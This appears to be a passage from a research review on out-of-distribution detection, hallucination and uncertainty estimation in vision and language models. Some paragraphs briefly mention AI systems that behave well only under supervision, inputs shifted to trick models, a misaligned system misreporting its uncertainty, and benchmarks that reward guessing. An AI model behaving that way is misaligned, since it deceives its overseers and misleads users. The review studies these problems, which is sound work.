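Pretraining on web data, combined with a list of extra words, nearly solved the easy test. But on SSB-hard, both MCM and NegLabel did slightly worse than softmax confidence on an ordinary network. When the familiar classes came from CIFAR-100, NegLabel also accepted 81% of house-number images as familiar, which Wu and colleagues attribute to the weak connection between pictures of digits and the words on its list.

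DynProto learns what the unfamiliar images look like while the detector is in use:

1. Score incoming images with a simple detector such as MCM, and store the features of those that score low, grouped by the class CLIP assigns them.
2. Cluster the stored features in each group and average each cluster to get an OOD prototype.
3. Compare each new image with these prototypes and with the average features of each known class, which come from labelled training images.

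An obviously strange image can thus help detect a less obvious one that resembles it. The comparison with MCM and NegLabel is uneven, since neither of those uses labelled images or a stream of test images. DynProto also needs enough unfamiliar images in the stream. With photographs of textures as the unfamiliar data, its FPR95 was 5.8% when half the images were unfamiliar, but 67.0% when only about one in 500 was, compared with 44.4% for NegLabel at that lower proportion. In many real applications, the proportion of unfamiliar images is probably closer to one in 500 than to one in two.

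A list of names is less useful for detecting shifts that have no name. Hospitals, for example, want to know whether a scan comes from a different scanner or a different kind of patient, as well as whether it shows an unlisted disease. *CLASP* (Islam, Panambur and colleagues, 2026) uses versions of CLIP adapted to medicine. The method records how well an image matches every class description at several layers of the image network, adds the image features, and measures the Mahalanobis distance from familiar images. In one test on microscope images of tissue, where the unfamiliar images differed in both content and equipment, it reached an AUROC of 87.5% with one medical model. With a second model, a plain distance between image features did better than CLASP. Islam and colleagues report that semantic shifts remain difficult.

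They also examined an earlier method that selects layers whose confidence scores for familiar images are closely clustered. How closely the scores clustered was only weakly related to how well the layers detected unfamiliar images. As with calibration, a measurement on familiar data alone did little to predict detection performance.

### Familiar questions with unknown answers

Language models pose a different problem, because a question can be ordinary and still have an answer the model never learned. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked a leading open model, DeepSeek-V3, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. The question is ordinary, since the web contains many statements about birthdays, but the model lacked this particular date.

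Kalai and colleagues estimate how often this happens from the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of the birthday statements concern people whose birthday appears only once, the chance that the next statement concerns someone not yet mentioned is also about 20%, by an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot infer one from others. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model's error rate after pretraining is at least the share of these single mentions, minus three corrections. Two of them add up to about 2 percentage points with 364 wrong dates per person and 100 million training examples. The third measures miscalibration, which ordinary pretraining keeps small.

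The proof converts a text generator into a classifier that counts a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above a fixed threshold. Kalai and colleagues test this classifier on an equal mixture of valid statements and random errors, and show that the generator's error rate is at least about twice the classifier's, again minus corrections. A generator that imitates the training text must therefore produce false birthdays if no classifier can tell them from true ones.

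In this theorem, the test questions come from the same distribution as the training questions, so even a perfect detector of distribution shift would not prevent the errors. Kalai and colleagues list OOD prompts as one further source of error. Their example is the question of whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier, which may be rare in the training data.

The theorem does not make such errors inevitable for every system. For example, a program that answers a fixed set of questions from a database, and otherwise replies "I don't know", makes no such errors. Plausible false statements from a language model are usually called "hallucinations", and on this account many of them are failures to abstain.

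### Semantic entropy

If a model has no basis for an answer, its answers may vary from one attempt to the next. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, use this variation as a warning. The difficulty is that correct answers also vary in wording. Their method has three steps:

1. Ask the model the same question several times, usually ten.
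2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which a second language model judges.
3. Compute the entropy over the groups instead of over the exact wordings.

Suppose a model answers "What is the capital of France?" ten times, with "Paris" four times, "It's Paris" three times and "France's capital is Paris" three times. The entropy over wordings is −(0.4 log₂ 0.4 + 2 × 0.3 log₂ 0.3), or 1.57 bits, but the semantic entropy is zero because all ten answers mean the same thing. If the model instead answers a question about a birthday with 3 July four times, 15 June three times and 1 January three times, both entropies are 1.57 bits. Only semantic entropy distinguishes the two cases. The full method weights answers by the probability the model gives them, though simple counts worked about as well.

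Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on questions about trivia, biology, general knowledge and arithmetic. Averaged over 30 combinations of task and model, its AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones was 79.0%, compared with 69.1% for entropy that ignores meaning. A classifier trained to predict errors from the model's internal features reached 68.7%, and it got worse when the questions differed from those it was trained on. Unlike semantic entropy, such a detector has to learn from examples, so it can have an OOD problem of its own.

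The method can group answers wrongly. When one answer gave the year in which a television service began and the others gave the exact day, it treated them as different and raised a false alarm. The more serious limitation is that a model can repeat the same mistake every time, for example because its training data contain a common misconception. The semantic entropy is then zero, just as an ensemble's disagreement is zero when every network labels an aeroplane a cat. *An Information–Theoretic Model of Abduction for Detecting Hallucinations in Explanations* similarly objects that explanations can be statistically confident and still invalid. Farquhar and colleagues accept the limitation and claim to detect only "confabulations", wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed.

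### Doubt about single details

A long answer may be right in most places and wrong in one name or date. *HalluEntity* (2025), by Yeh and colleagues, tests whether uncertainty scores can find the false details in biographies. The simplest score is the likelihood of the words in question. Of the more elaborate ones, SAR gives more weight to words that matter for the meaning, and Focus concentrates on informative words and carries doubt forward from earlier ones. These are some of the AUROC values:

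| Model used to compute the score | Likelihood | Entropy | SAR | Focus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 56.8% | 57.1% | 67.2% | 78.4% |
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 57.4% | 56.7% | 66.7% | 77.9% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 55.7% | 57.1% | 67.5% | 76.7% |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | 56.1% | 56.9% | 67.4% | 76.8% |

A word's likelihood under a language model is barely better than guessing for detecting false words, because an unlikely word may instead be an unusual name or one of several good ways to continue the sentence. Using larger models made almost no difference, but a score based on the right words raised the AUROC by about 20 points.

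Simple confidence works better when each answer can be worded only one way. Plaut and collaborators gave 15 language models multiple-choice questions and recorded the probability of the chosen letter. In models trained for chat, these probabilities were poorly calibrated, but they still helped to predict which answers were right, as softmax confidence does in image classifiers.

### Rewards for guessing

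Even if a model's internal probabilities indicate that an answer may be wrong, its developers still have to get it to abstain. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage abstention. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed give no credit for "I don't know", so a guess can raise a model's score but not lower it. Suppose two models can each correctly answer 60 of 100 questions, and a guess on the other 40 is right a quarter of the time. If one model abstains on those 40 and the other guesses, the first scores 60 and the second scores 70. Developers who choose models by such scores will tend to choose the one that guesses. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* likewise connects confabulation to training objectives that reward fluent answers over abstention.

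They propose stating a confidence target t in each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t ÷ (1 − t) points. With t = 0.8 the penalty is 4, so an answer with a 60% chance of being right scores 0.6 − 0.4 × 4 = −1 on average, and the model should abstain. Answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above 80%. This is Chow's rule applied to exams, with a loss of 0.2 for abstaining. In the example, the model that abstains still scores 60, but the one that guesses falls to −50.

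Kalai and colleagues want these penalties in the main benchmarks, because a few dedicated hallucination tests would not change what developers optimise. Their argument about incentives is convincing, but it does not show how much less models would guess if the grading changed.

Some tests already measure abstention. AA-Omniscience, run by the independent firm Artificial Analysis, asks factual questions and allows a model to decline. The firm's "hallucination rate" is

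wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + abstentions),

or the share of the questions a model failed to answer correctly on which it answered anyway.

The rate is easy to misread as the share of answers that are wrong. Consider two imaginary models:

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Hallucination rate | Share of its answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 60 | 20 | 20 | 50% | 25% |
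| Second model | 20 | 8 | 72 | 10% | 29% |

The second model abstains far more readily, but a user who receives an answer from it should trust that answer slightly less.

The hallucination rate also does not measure calibration, which compares stated confidence with accuracy. A model that answered every question and gave an accurate confidence each time would be perfectly calibrated, yet its hallucination rate would be 100%. A model that refused every question would score 0%. The rate does not measure OOD detection either, because it depends only on whether the answer was right, not on whether the question resembled the training data. It also counts every wrong answer as a guess, including errors that a model learned from its training text and repeats each time.

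A score based on one attempt per question can also hide how consistent a model is. Suppose two models each answer 97% of questions correctly on a single try. The first fails on the same 3% every time, so it answers 97% of the questions correctly on all of five tries. The second has an independent 3% chance of error on every try, so it answers only about 86% of them correctly all five times. Taking the most common of several answers would remove nearly all of the second model's errors but none of the first's.

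### Caution as a safety strategy

Errors do more harm when a model acts than when it only answers questions. Plaut argues that caution in unfamiliar situations is a central part of AI safety. Plaut reasons that developers are unlikely to deploy a system that behaved badly in training, so if it behaves badly later, a likely reason is that deployment differs from training. Plaut applies this to attempts to trick a model into giving harmful help, which deliberately shift its inputs, and to systems that behave well only while people supervise them.

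Better training cannot remove every such failure, because the training data may not determine the right action. Plaut gives the example of a robot that learned to make coffee on an uncluttered surface. If it later finds a vase there, its training is consistent with both breaking the vase and protecting it. Constant supervision would resolve the ambiguity but require too many people. Plaut therefore proposes that the system recognise when it is uncertain or in an unfamiliar situation, and then ask for help or fall back on a safe action.

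Existing out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors may not be good at deciding when an agent should ask for help. In the video game CoinRun, Plaut's group trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the right-hand wall. They then compared rules for when the agent should hand control to an expert. Ensembles and another established OOD method did no better than asking for help at random at the start of a level. Asking when the agent's highest action probability was low worked better. So did asking with a fixed probability at every step, which brings in help on levels that take too long, but this works only because running to the wall does no harm in this game. Plaut suggests that a small object in a new place is a subtler change than those usually studied in OOD detection research.

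Plaut's group got better results with language models. In 144 simulated tasks with tools such as web browsers, the researchers told 12 models that they could stop, and listed the circumstances in which they must. Average safety rose by 0.40 and helpfulness fell by 0.03, both on a scale from 0 to 3. Plaut acknowledges that a general reminder to be careful might have helped as much. The result also comes from a single benchmark, scored by another language model.

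An agent that asks for help in unfamiliar states can provably come to perform nearly as well as its mentor while asking less and less often, even if some mistakes are irreparable. The proof assumes that what the agent learns in one state carries over to similar ones, and that it can compute similarity perfectly, which presupposes that OOD detection is already solved.

Plaut also says the agenda does not cover failures already present in training, harm from several agents that are each safe alone, or most privacy problems. A system with bad aims might misreport its uncertainty, so Plaut intends the method as part of training and not as a monitor to catch such a system. The exclusion of failures already present in training matters most for language models. A model that states a false birthday is making the sort of error it already makes on its training distribution, so caution is needed even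 without a distribution shift.

### What larger models change

Some failures that seem to come from unfamiliar inputs disappear as models improve. Kalai and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while R1, a step-by-step reasoning model from the same company, counts letters reliably. They conclude that V3's errors were probably due more to the model's weakness than to any distribution shift.

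Evidence is mixed on whether uncertainty scores predict errors better in larger models. The AUROC of semantic entropy stayed between 78% and 81% for models from 7 to 70 billion parameters. Farquhar and colleagues did see improvement with size when they asked a model to judge whether its own answer was true. Plaut's group found that answer probabilities predicted errors on multiple-choice questions better in more capable models, although chat models' probabilities remained miscalibrated. Detection of false details in biographies did not improve with model size.

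Scale therefore seems to shift the problem more than solve it. Web training data includes aeroplanes, so the old test of showing an aeroplane to a cat-and-dog classifier is now easy. The difficult images are those close to a class the user has named. The 2025 objection to detectors built on classifiers still applies to these images, because a score can measure how well an image fits the listed names without measuring whether it belongs to any of them. In text, the difficulty has shifted from strange questions to ordinary ones whose answers the model doesn't know. With more training data, some facts that appeared once will appear often, but the added data will also contain new facts that appear only once. Search can supply many of the missing answers, but when it finds nothing, a model graded only on right answers can still score higher by guessing than by saying it doesn't know.
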